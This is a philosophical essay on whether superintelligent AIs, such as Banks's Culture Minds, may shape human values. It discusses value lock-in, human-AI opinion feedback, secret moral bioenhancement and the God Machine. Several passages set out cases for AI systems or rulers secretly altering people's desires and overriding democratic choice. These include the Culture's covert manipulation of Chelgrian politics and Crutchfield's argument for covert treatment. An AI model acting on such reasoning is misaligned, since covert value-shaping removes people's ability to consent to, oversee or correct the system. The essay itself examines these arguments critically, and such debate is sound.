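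Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. With three voters, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any single voter. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that some of the 101 voters copy a source, such as a newspaper, that is also right 60 per cent of the time. Each voter is still as reliable as before.

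| Voters who copy the source | Voters who judge independently | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 11 | 90 | 91% |
| 21 | 80 | 71% |
| 31 | 70 | 61% |
| 51 or more | 50 or fewer | 60% |

With 51 copiers, the source controls a majority, so the other 50 votes make no difference. Most of the damage is already done with far fewer copiers. When the source is wrong, 21 copiers all make the same mistake, and the remaining voters usually can't outvote them.

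Voters can also lose their independence without copying anyone. Secret ballots prevent one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters still tend to make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or a language. The Culture's citizens share all three, since they speak Marain, learn from Minds with similar values and read the same information network. Taken at face value, Condorcet's theorem would make thirty trillion voters practically infallible, but adding voters doesn't correct a misconception they all share.

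Suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in ten, perhaps because a witness who seems honest is lying. Each voter is right 40 per cent of the time on those questions and 60 per cent of the time on the rest. A majority of the 101 voters would then be right on about 98 per cent of the ordinary questions but only about 2 per cent of the misleading ones, or roughly 88 per cent overall. Adding more voters could never raise the overall figure above 90 per cent. To do better, the group would need somebody with different evidence.

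The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. A vote on whether a bridge is safe fits this assumption, but a vote on how to balance privacy against safety may not. If Berlin is right, some political questions have no correct answer for a group to find, however large or independent the group is.

### Copying a Mind

Few people would object to copying a source that was nearly always right. If a Mind is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a citizen who follows it will do far better than she would alone. Over 10,000 decisions, the Mind would make ten mistakes, while a group of 101 independent voters would make about 200. A society that cared only about the number of mistakes would let the Mind decide.

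But if everyone copies the Mind, nobody will notice its ten mistakes. The voters may make worse decisions than the Mind and still be useful for checking its decisions. If they vote on all 10,000 questions before hearing its answers, and their mistakes are independent of the Mind's, they will disagree with it on nearly all of its ten mistakes and on about 200 questions where it was right. Someone could then re-examine about 210 decisions instead of 10,000 and expect to find almost every error.

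This works only if the voters know something about the question. If each were right half the time, the majority would disagree with the Mind on about 5,000 decisions, which would hardly narrow the search. Human voters may well do no better than chance on the engineering of an Orbital. They are more likely to have something to add about their own lives. A Mind might predict that residents will enjoy a new transport system, but the residents will find out whether they do when they use it.

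Other Minds could do the checking instead, and they would do it much better on technical questions. But they would be less help in judging how people ought to live if they shared the first Mind's values. A population that the Minds had taught their own view of a good life would also be less help.

### The Chelgrian civil war

In *Look to Windward*, Banks imagined well-meaning Minds making a terrible mistake. The Chelgrians are an advanced species with a rigid caste system. According to the review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), the system had lasted for thousands of years, and the higher castes treated the lowest as barely human. The Culture wanted to end this injustice, so it secretly manipulated Chelgrian politics until someone from a low caste won high office and began to reform the system.

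The lower castes gained control of the military and started a short, brutal war of revenge against the higher castes. It ended only after the Culture admitted what it had done. Jacobs writes in The New Atlantis that billions of Chelgrians died, and that Banks never explains why the Minds failed to foresee the war. A review of the novel in Strange Horizons points out that neither good intentions nor the Minds' great intelligence can guarantee good results.

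Secrecy probably made the mistake harder to prevent. The Minds could not openly ask Chelgrians what would happen if the lower castes gained power, because the question would have revealed the plan. So the people who knew most about the hatred between castes had no chance to object. A vote among the Culture's citizens would have helped much less than asking Chelgrians, since most citizens knew almost nothing about Chel and would have shared the Minds' dislike of caste.

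To its credit, the Culture confessed its error, though it could hardly have missed it, because the Chelgrians were fighting a war. If the Minds made an equally serious mistake about their own citizens, they might see no sign of it. Suppose they wrongly concluded that people live better without ambition, and raised a generation that had none. Probably nobody in that generation would protest, and the Minds could take the calm as evidence that they had been right.

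### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis worried about this kind of mistake in *The Abolition of Man*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1943 (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including earlier generations over later ones. Normally each generation rebels against the one before, which limits that power. But if one generation learned to make its descendants into whatever it liked, everyone born afterwards would be subject to its choices. Even within that generation, a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would decide for billions.

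Teachers have always tried to form their pupils, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would have more power to do so and would also see values differently. A traditional teacher passes on values that he believes he must obey himself, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. The Conditioners would treat values as something to manufacture. Lewis compared them to a poultry-keeper, who makes the birds one way or another for purposes they know nothing about.

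He then asked how the Conditioners would decide which values to produce. They can't appeal to duty, because they also have to decide whether people should keep a sense of duty. As he put it, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." The same goes for every other moral standard. The Conditioners can act only on whatever they happen to want, so later generations can hope for happiness only if the Conditioners' kinder impulses are the stronger ones. Lewis thought the only escape was to accept an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, that binds both rulers and ruled.

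The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this argument in a January 2024 essay on the power that people who build advanced AI might gain over future values. He takes the concern seriously but thinks Lewis relies too much on fear. If shaping values were always tyranny without an objective moral law, that would be unpleasant, but it wouldn't show that such a law exists. And if there isn't one, Lewis's reasoning would also condemn ordinary parents. A Roman father who teaches his son to admire dying for his country would be what Lewis calls a poultry-keeper, though with less power.

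Carlsmith also thinks the Conditioners could decide without an outside standard. If they could make everyone love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because they care about joy and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they are relying on one of the values they are supposed to be judging. Carlsmith answers that people have to judge from the values they have, and that doing so isn't confused just because they could change those values. This explains how the Minds could choose without their choice seeming arbitrary to them. But a Conditioner who already loved cruelty could use the same reasoning to decide to make everyone else love it too.

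Carlsmith also objects that creating people with values you favour need not be tyranny. In his example, a rolling boulder is about to press a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You have influenced the future's values, but you haven't broken into Alice's house and altered her brain, and Bob can still think and choose for himself.

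He admits it could be. He imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Every copy is glad to exist and nobody has had their values overwritten, so the harm is hard to find in any single life. One problem with this future is that if the dictator was wrong about how to live, everyone would share his mistake.

### How values could become permanent

The dictator's future would be a case of value lock-in, which BorisTheBrave also suspected in the Culture. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses how lock-in could happen in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), using a more exact definition by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values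 outside it.

MacAskill wants this definition to cover rulers who could change their views and their society but never will. The Culture might therefore count as locked in even if its citizens could vote tomorrow to reorganise everything, as long as everyone with power was almost certain not to want to.

A society without disagreement might keep its values indefinitely, even though no earlier set of values has lasted forever. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. Past rulers died, could not fully control what their successors valued, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks advanced AI might remove all of these limits, though he is not confident that it will.

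MacAskill describes one method in which a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce it. The AI either runs the country or oversees its robot police and army. The rulers store copies of the AI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. They reload the original to check that the working system's goals haven't changed as it learns. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagree about the US Constitution.

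Rulers might also design the next generation to support them. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship is more likely to have subjects like these than the secretly hostile ones people usually picture. The regime would not need to watch them. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, a society that gives every child the moral views it already holds may stop making moral progress.

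People in the Culture live much longer than we do, so generations replace each other more slowly. Nine thousand years spans about 24 of their 375-year lifetimes, compared with more than 110 of our 80-year lifetimes. The Culture's Minds may not have to die at all. But the Peace faction's departure shows that the Culture's people could still divide over a basic question long after its founding, which is evidence against complete lock-in at that time.

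Some lock-in might be good. Few people would mind if humanity became permanently unable to bring back slavery. But most societies have been confident about some values that later generations rejected. A slave-owning society that could make its values permanent might have used that power to protect slavery. Carlsmith therefore thinks that humanity should become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its values, and that the process should be fair and inclusive. He doesn't think leaving the future to chance is always better, since a future left to chance isn't guided by concern for anyone's welfare.

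### Feedback between people and AI

Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from what those people write. At each stage, someone may mistake a repeated opinion for independent support.

In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone regularly takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The people tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person then treats this report as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier.

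Whether the group reaches the truth depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the AI trusts each person and by how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as equal to one's own, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. The group eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, and almost certainly never does if it is more than 1. With 100 people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 when trust in both directions is above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

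The group goes wrong because each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies their confidence, while each new measurement only adds to it. With a product of 1.1, one unit of confidence grows to nearly 14,000 after 100 round trips. By then, the group is so confident in an early error that new measurements hardly change its belief. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, a product of 0.9 led the group towards the truth, while a product of 1.1 led it to a confident false belief in each of 15 runs.

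The result depends on people never learning to give the AI's report less weight, which they could do if they knew it was repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion may counteract the effect. The AI in the model has no special knowledge, so it doesn't resemble a Mind much on questions of fact. It resembles one more closely on questions of value if the Minds learn what is good partly by listening to people whom earlier Minds have taught.

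The team also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority but only summarised what the 100 believed. On all four topics, including whether population decline would be good for young people, the group's opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. Opinions on the legacy of the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had begun in two opposed camps. But language models told to trust an authority may change their opinions more easily than people do, and the simulation introduced no new evidence.

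Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's GPT models. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related concepts, and measured how far apart they were. They focused on ideas about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, these became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 but more varied in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

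If the models were feeding people's opinions back to them, variety should fall faster after each update, because the new version has learned from more recent human writing. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for other influences, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

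Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The data also show what people discussed with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who starts using GPT-4 mainly to edit sermons will mention a narrower range of moral ideas without changing their opinions. The researchers suggest that AI companies could learn more by running randomised trials over longer periods, since the companies control which chatbot each user gets.

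## Whether people may be made morally better without their consent

Even someone who values disagreement would be glad if nobody wanted to wipe out humanity. In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that preventing such a disaster may require changing human nature. They thought that people's moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple weapons, which is why we care most about those close to us and about the near future. Technology has since given us the power to harm everyone on Earth. They proposed moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to improve people's moral motivation. Philosophers have debated this proposal in detail, and many of their arguments also apply to the Minds.

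Persson and Savulescu say in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so advances in technology and intelligence can help the worst people more than the best. They doubt that moral education alone can keep up. Suppose one person in 100 million would release a deadly virus if they knew how to make one, which would be 80 people in a population of eight billion. If making the virus became easy, a treatment with a 99 per cent chance of working on each of them would still leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one remained dangerous. The example supports the worry about rare individuals, but it also shows that a treatment would have to be almost perfect.

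Banks had a similar worry. He wondered whether humanity would have to lose any genes for xenophobia. He also told Roberts that people turn to violence too quickly and aren't critical enough of authority, and that genes might contribute to these faults too. He said he was glad he wouldn't have to sit on the ethics committee that decided whether to do the experiments.

Nobody has a treatment like this. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, repeat a crude suggestion from their book, to make men's capacity for sympathy more like women's, which they think is generally greater. Their most persistent critic, the bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thinks the only reliable methods are upbringing, education and general improvements to people's thinking. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, notes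 that the drug ecstasy already makes people feel compassion. But it can make them behave worse when morality requires them to follow an abstract principle or help someone far away.

A woman might believe she ought to give money to the poor but always spend it on herself. Harris thinks she only needs to know what is right and find the resolve to do it. Persson and Savulescu reply that finding the resolve is a matter of motivation, which is what they want to strengthen. They also want people to feel sympathy for the right reasons, so they would not count a drug as an enhancement if it produced sympathy whether or not anyone was suffering.

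### A machine that stops murders

Savulescu and Persson's most famous example goes much further than a drug. In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), they imagine a computer that monitors every human mind and can change a person's thoughts within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It acts only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide to commit one of these, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

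For example, a man might break into his rival's house with a knife. As he forms the intention to kill, the machine removes it, and he goes home without knowing why he changed his mind. If he then decides to steal the silver, the machine does nothing, because Persson and Savulescu regard its interference as bad in itself and think only preventing a much greater evil can justify it. They also don't strictly count the machine as moral enhancement, because it takes away the man's ability to murder without making him any kinder.

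Savulescu and Persson think people living under the God Machine would still have extensive freedom. They could choose careers, quarrel with their neighbours and cheat on their taxes. Someone who considered murder but rejected it for her own reasons would have decided as freely as anyone does now, since the machine would not have intervened. Fischer reasons the same way when he says that a man can freely stay in a room he doesn't know is locked. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson comparing the machine to the law: "We are not free to commit serious crime even now". But people can break a law and take the punishment, whereas the machine makes the crime impossible.

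Harris objects that virtue requires the "freedom to fall", an idea he takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God leaves Adam and Eve able to disobey him. He thinks choosing good loses much of its value if people can't choose evil. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it prevented people from autonomously choosing to try to be good. He has also called the God Machine "horrific", compared living under it to slavery, and complained that it would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes.

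Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from theft and tax evasion. They think some acts have such horrific results that it is better overall to prevent them, whatever people might learn from committing them. They quote Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan tells his brother about a couple who abused their little daughter, then asks why anyone should want to know good and evil if it requires such suffering. In their view, any value in the torturer's freedom is tiny compared with the harm to the victim.

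This is a strong reply for the worst crimes, because a murder victim loses every freedom. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, agrees that anyone who appeals to the freedom to fall still has to explain why it matters more than getting people to behave morally. But the reply doesn't justify the machine's secrecy. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people could not properly praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts. Someone who remembers giving up a plan to kill can't tell whether she or the machine changed her mind. A machine that told people afterwards what it had changed would prevent just as many murders and largely solve this problem.

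Harris also asked how anyone would regulate or challenge such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts it prevents. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, would be on a permanent black list, and others on a permanent white list. If members were about to vote to take an act off either list, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy but point out that democracies make terrible mistakes.

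The permanent lists weaken the claim that the machine would leave people mostly free. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing the innocent is wrong, but people disagree about who is innocent and what counts as killing them. Politicians have to decide whether to allow abortion, and whether an air force may bomb a weapons factory when civilians live next door. If the machine interpreted the black list strictly, it could end these debates by altering the people having them.

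Sparrow concludes that the machine removes its subjects' freedom altogether, not just their freedom to murder, because its techniques could control any motive. He compares it to a kind master, who dominates his slave even without interfering. This conclusion seems too strong if people could inspect the machine and switch it off. Persson and Savulescu's assembly would give people some of this control, but not when the machine can change the minds of those who are supposed to check it.

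### The case for keeping it secret

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, the people receiving it should not know that they are.

1. Only moral bioenhancement can prevent "ultimate harm", which means the end of humanity or suffering so great that life is no longer worth living. The treatment is also safe and effective.
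2. Ultimate harm would be so bad that whatever is necessary to prevent it, and will succeed, ought to go ahead. Moral bioenhancement should therefore be compulsory.
3. A programme that protects whole populations is a matter of public health, so we should judge it by the ethics of public health. These permit restrictions, such as quarantine, that would be wrong in treating an individual patient.
4. By those standards, a secret programme is better than an open one.
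5. Therefore, if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret.

Crutchfield assumes the first premise, that the treatment should be compulsory, and doesn't defend it at length because he wants to show what follows from it. He imagines doctors giving children the treatment along with their vaccinations, without telling the parents or recording it. He also suggests delivering it through the public water supply.

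Two published replies focus on the third and fourth premises. Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, denies that the programme would be a permissible public health measure. According to Crutchfield's summary, Zambrano thinks officials may restrict liberty only when they can identify the harm and how it will happen, and have direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the measure. "Ultimate harm" is too vague to meet these conditions. Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, answers that the conditions would also rule out tobacco taxes and quarantine for a new disease that nobody understands. He is probably right, but quarantine is public and temporary, and the patient can demand an explanation.

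Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert*, accepts the comparison with public health but doubts that a secret programme would do better.

| Value | Crutchfield's comparison | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Fewer people would escape a secret programme, and nobody would suffer from knowing about it. | Austin-Eames: many people might be happy to know about it, and there could be riots if the secret got out. |
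| Liberty | Nobody would have to fine or imprison people who refused. | Austin-Eames: hiding a restriction from people doesn't make them freer. |
| Equality and fairness | The rich couldn't buy their way out, and doctors couldn't refuse to take part. | A few insiders would know what they had done to everyone else. |
| Transparency, solidarity and trust | An open programme does better, but these values matter less. | Austin-Eames: it depends how much of each value people would lose. |
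| Autonomy | People more easily accept new values as their own if they don't know where the values came from. | Zambrano: this doesn't make the values theirs. |

Austin-Eames's main objection is that Crutchfield compares the loss of trust with ultimate harm itself, when he should compare it with the extra risk of ultimate harm from running the programme openly. Austin-Eames imagines a government disguising Covid vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3 per cent of people in the UK had refused the Covid vaccine by the summer of 2021, so the deception would have gained very little.

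The vaccine example may understate how useful secrecy would be, because a vaccination campaign can succeed even if some people refuse, whereas one killer with a deadly virus may cause a disaster. Suppose an otherwise perfect treatment missed 3 per cent of people at random. If the world had 80 potential killers, the treatment would have a 91 per cent chance of missing at least one. Killers would also be more likely to refuse. But even a secret programme would have to be almost perfect to solve the problem. To bring the chance of missing a killer below 5 per cent, it could fail with no more than about one person in 1,600.

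A covert programme would also be hard to keep secret. If 1,000 people knew about it and each had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of a leak within the first year would be 63 per cent. Crutchfield suggests that administrators who received the treatment too might be more strongly motivated to keep the secret, but they might equally become more honest and so more likely to reveal it. If it did leak, people could reasonably wonder what else was in their vaccines, and some might refuse ones that would have saved their lives.

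In a later book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield defends a treatment that is both compulsory and secret. Austin-Eames reports that the book cites evidence that many people are content for officials to make policy out of sight, as long as they can look into it when they want to. But people can't look into a programme they have never heard of, vote to end it or sue those responsible. Doctors would also struggle to discover side effects if their patients' records didn't mention the treatment.

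Crutchfield and his critics disagree most sharply about autonomy. Crutchfield thinks people who know that someone has altered their values will find it hard to accept those values as their own, so secrecy protects authenticity. Zambrano objects that, by this reasoning, people would be just as authentic if an evil genius secretly made them worse. Crutchfield accepts this. He says that everything we think has causes outside us, and that a shop, for example, makes people want watermelon by putting watermelons near the entrance.

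But a customer can notice the display, remember that she doesn't like watermelon and walk past. A secret moral treatment gives her no such chance. If values count as authentic whenever they seem authentic, a shaper can meet the condition by deceiving people thoroughly enough. Austin-Eames thinks an open programme protects autonomy better because people can at least refuse and face the penalty.

Crutchfield acknowledges that someone who is certain that secret moral treatment is wrong can accept his reasoning and conclude that moral treatment shouldn't be compulsory. He doubts that a voluntary programme would prevent ultimate harm, because the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer. That may be true, but it is a reason to look for other protections, such as controlling access to dangerous viruses.

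### Deciding who is morally better

Like Habermas on genetic design, Sparrow worries about the relationship between those who carry out moral enhancement and those who receive it. A teacher who tells a child to share toys should be able to give reasons the child could accept, even if the child is too young to understand them. Someone who alters the child's brain to make her share treats her as an object to adjust. Sparrow thinks this makes her less free even if the teacher's lesson would have had the same effect on her brain.

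Anyone who sets out to improve other people morally would also have to claim to know what morality requires. People disagree about how much weight altruism and a sense of justice should each have, even if both may sound uncontroversial. A judge with more sympathy and less concern for rules might be kinder to the defendant and less fair to the victim. Those running any real programme would have to choose between such combinations. Even if a majority approved the choice, that majority would be imposing its morality on everyone else.

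If scientists could measure how moral people were, Sparrow thinks someone would soon argue that the most moral should rule, as Plato argued about the wise. Enhanced citizens might receive extra votes. If a fifth of the population had five votes each and everyone else had one, that fifth could outvote all the others. Dictators have long claimed to be uniquely fit to govern, and a bogus science of morality would give them an excuse.

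Asking flawed human beings to choose the treatment raises a further problem. If people are too selfish and short-sighted to deal with climate change, it is hard to see why we should trust them with a technology that could make everybody obedient. Sparrow argues that a society with institutions good enough to use the technology safely probably wouldn't need it. He thinks war and climate change have political causes, such as inequality and rewards for selfish behaviour, that drugs would not remove.

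The Minds largely avoid the problem of flawed enhancers, since they are far more capable than humans and seem to be kinder. But that makes Sparrow's worry about moral superiors more pressing. Sparrow concedes that if some citizens really were morally superior, perhaps they should have more power, though people who believe in political equality have reason not to create such a situation. The Culture already contains such beings. Each Mind officially has one vote, like anyone else, but a Mind that rewrote the voters' morality would have far more influence than that vote allows.

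### The murderer and the slap-drone

The Culture offers murderers treatment, but it also has slap-drones follow them for life, which can stop them from killing again without changing what they want. Banks mentions milder measures for people who are merely violent.

Suppose Teren has killed a rival, and the Minds can choose between two methods that are both certain to stop him from killing again. They can give him a slap-drone, or they can secretly remove his wish to kill while he sleeps.

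The drone may be harder to live with than the alteration. For centuries, everyone Teren meets will know what he did, and few people will invite him to dinner. If the Minds alter him, he can live like anyone else and will never suspect they did. A hedonist would probably choose the alteration.

But the drone does not alter Teren's mind. He can resent it, argue that he no longer needs it, and perhaps come to understand why killing was wrong. If he reforms, he will have done it for reasons he accepts. The drone also restricts him openly, so other citizens can object if it starts stopping him from doing harmless things, whereas neither he nor anyone else could object if the Minds altered him secretly. So giving Teren a drone respects him more than secretly altering him would, even though it embarrasses him more.

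The answer changes if Teren hates his violent impulses and asks the Minds to remove them. Refusing him would then be disrespectful. Sparrow accepts that people may use drugs to control their own behaviour. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* disagrees, arguing that directly changing someone's attitudes bypasses their reasoning and makes them a passive recipient even if they consent. This seems too strict in Teren's case, because he has already thought about his wish to kill and rejected it, and the treatment would carry out his decision.

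Teren's consent means more if he loses nothing by refusing. Banks says the drone stays for life and doesn't mention removing it from murderers who accept treatment, so Teren apparently can't get rid of it by agreeing. The Culture is tougher on AIs with similar personality problems. Banks writes that they can choose between cooperative redesign, a more limited role, and a constrained exile, so an AI that accepts redesign may do so because it is afraid of exile.

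The drone is harder to prefer for a whole population. Suppose one person in 100,000 would commit murder if nobody intervened. A full Orbital of 50 billion people would contain 500,000 future murderers. If they got drones only after they had killed, at least 500,000 people would die, assuming each murderer had a different victim. Giving everyone a drone at birth would save those lives, but 50 billion people would spend their lives under guard, nearly all of them needlessly. Removing the wish to kill would disturb most people much less, because they would never have acted on it.

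So the case for alteration is stronger for a population than for Teren, at least if people know about it. The Minds could propose the treatment, publish everything they knew about its effects and let citizens vote. Anyone who didn't want it could have a slap-drone instead. This would still put pressure on people who had done nothing wrong, but it would protect potential victims without forcing anyone to have their mind altered. Those who stayed unaltered might also notice if the treatment had unexpected effects.

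These arguments don't carry over to ordinary political views. Someone who wants 90 per cent of her habitat to be parkland threatens nobody, so a slap-drone would have nothing to prevent. It could affect the result of a vote on the question only by stopping her from voting, which everyone would recognise as tyranny. Secretly changing how much parkland she wants would have the same effect on the result.

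It can be difficult to improve people's morals without changing their politics. Persson and Savulescu hope that greater sympathy would lead people to do more for the global poor, but people also vote on foreign aid. Suppose 45 per cent of a country's voters support doubling it, and a treatment for sympathy wins over a fifth of the rest. Support rises to 56 per cent, so the treatment changes the result of the vote. More aid might be an excellent policy, but some of its opponents may have had good evidence that the money was being wasted, and they would have lost without anyone addressing that evidence.

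Xenophobia falls between murder and parkland, because it leads some people to attack foreigners and others to vote against immigration. A treatment that stopped people from hating strangers could still leave them free to argue about how immigration affects housing and wages. One that made them welcome any number of immigrants would also settle immigration policy. Banks also suggested that people are too uncritical of authority. If the Minds corrected this, their citizens would be more likely to ask what else the Minds had changed.

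## What could give powerful minds the right to shape values

A citizen who learned that the Minds had changed her values might ask what gave them the right. The Minds' best answer is that people do better when they follow a Mind than when they decide alone. Under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, an answer like this can be enough to justify authority.

### Authority as a service

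In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how one person could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. He answers that an authority must serve the people it directs. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that a person act better on the reasons she already has by following the authority's directives than by not following them. The independence condition requires that the question be one where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself.

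Suppose Oda, the citizen whose upbringing the Minds planned, wants to cross a bridge. If she judged the safety of 10,000 bridges herself, she would be wrong about 1,000 of them, while the Hub would be wrong about one. The Hub has authority over her about bridges because following it helps her avoid drowning, which she already has reason to do, and because it hardly matters whether she judges the bridge herself. The Hub might also predict better than she could whom she would enjoy living with, but most people would want to choose a partner themselves, even if they chose badly.

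By this reasoning, the Minds have authority over many practical matters in the Culture, whether or not anyone voted for them.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold similarly conclude that if we give machines general intelligence, we will have to give them "moral authority, too". They reason that humans often treat one another terribly, so a superintelligent machine that behaved no better would be very dangerous. In one of their examples, an AI shares out a health service's resources more fairly than people can, but senior doctors lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold worry that machines might restrict people so skilfully that nobody would notice, and ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

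### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Price and Vold's argument has a similar gap, because a machine could have excellent moral judgment and only give advice.

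Estlund defended his view in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more power over policy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued that even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and that this is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept the economists' authority. He added in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be good answers to what makes someone boss, but that "Because I know best" is one only if the claim to know best is generally acceptable, though it needn't satisfy people whose views are crazy.

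Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has a different reply, which Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* recommends. He argues that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, which is a reason to take votes away from badly informed voters. He doesn't claim that expertise itself entitles anyone to power. His argument could help the Minds defend their control of an Orbital's transport, because somebody has to run it, and humans who insisted on running it badly would put their neighbours at risk. Oda's tastes, however, don't need anyone to run them. If the Minds left them alone, she would still have tastes,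 and no important job would go undone.

The Minds pass Estlund's test only if no reasonable person could doubt that they know best. Hardly anyone in the Culture doubts it, but that isn't enough to pass, since a shaped society might contain no doubters only because the Minds had raised everyone not to doubt.

### Directives and desires

Even if knowing best gives the Minds authority, that authority might not extend to changing what people want. Suppose the bridge is unsafe. The Hub could keep Oda equally safe by telling her to stay off it or by secretly making her lose interest in the island.

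If the Hub tells Oda to stay off the bridge, it gives her a directive. Himma's *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's view that an authority's decision is meant to "replace the reasons on which it depends". Oda therefore stops judging the girders for herself and does as the Hub says. She still wants to see the island and can ask when the bridge will reopen. If the Hub instead changes what she wants, it gives her nothing to obey. Raz's theory doesn't cover that case, because it explains when people should follow directives.

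Raz's test also needs a fixed standard, because it compares how well someone acts on her reasons with and without an authority's help. If Oda's only reason to visit the island is that she wants to, the Hub removes that reason when it removes the want. She would then act on all her remaining reasons, but only in the way that Mara satisfied all her remaining wants after a shaper deleted the others.

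Some reasons may not depend on what people want. A man who enjoys cruelty has a reason not to be cruel even if he doesn't care about that reason, and he would act on it more often if he changed. The Hub could direct him to take a treatment or spend a year looking after people like those he has hurt. He would know about the directive, could argue with it, and would take part in the change himself.

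So Raz's test might support some value shaping, provided it works through an open instruction and serves reasons that don't depend on the person's wants. The independence condition limits it further, because what to care about is one of the things people most plausibly ought to decide for themselves. The case for overriding that choice is much stronger with a violent man than with Oda, whose opinion about parkland hurts nobody. It is also stronger with small children, who can't yet make that choice, but authority over their values should shrink as they grow up.

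### Approval that power has produced

The Minds could also argue that their citizens approve of being shaped. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people in power need a justification like this if they claim authority over others. The Spartans treated the helots, the people they had enslaved, as enemies, and during at least one period incoming officials declared war on them. The Spartans used force without claiming that the helots ought to obey. But rulers who say it is wrong to resist them must give their subjects a reason.

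Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, also proposes a critical theory principle: people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count toward its success if that same power produced their acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets this as a ban on circular justifications of power.

Suppose 99 per cent of the Culture's citizens vote to let the Minds go on shaping them. If the Minds taught them to vote that way, the vote shows only that the teaching worked. Newey makes the same point about ordinary governments in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, writing that people's willingness to accept a regime "may simply be an artefact of power".

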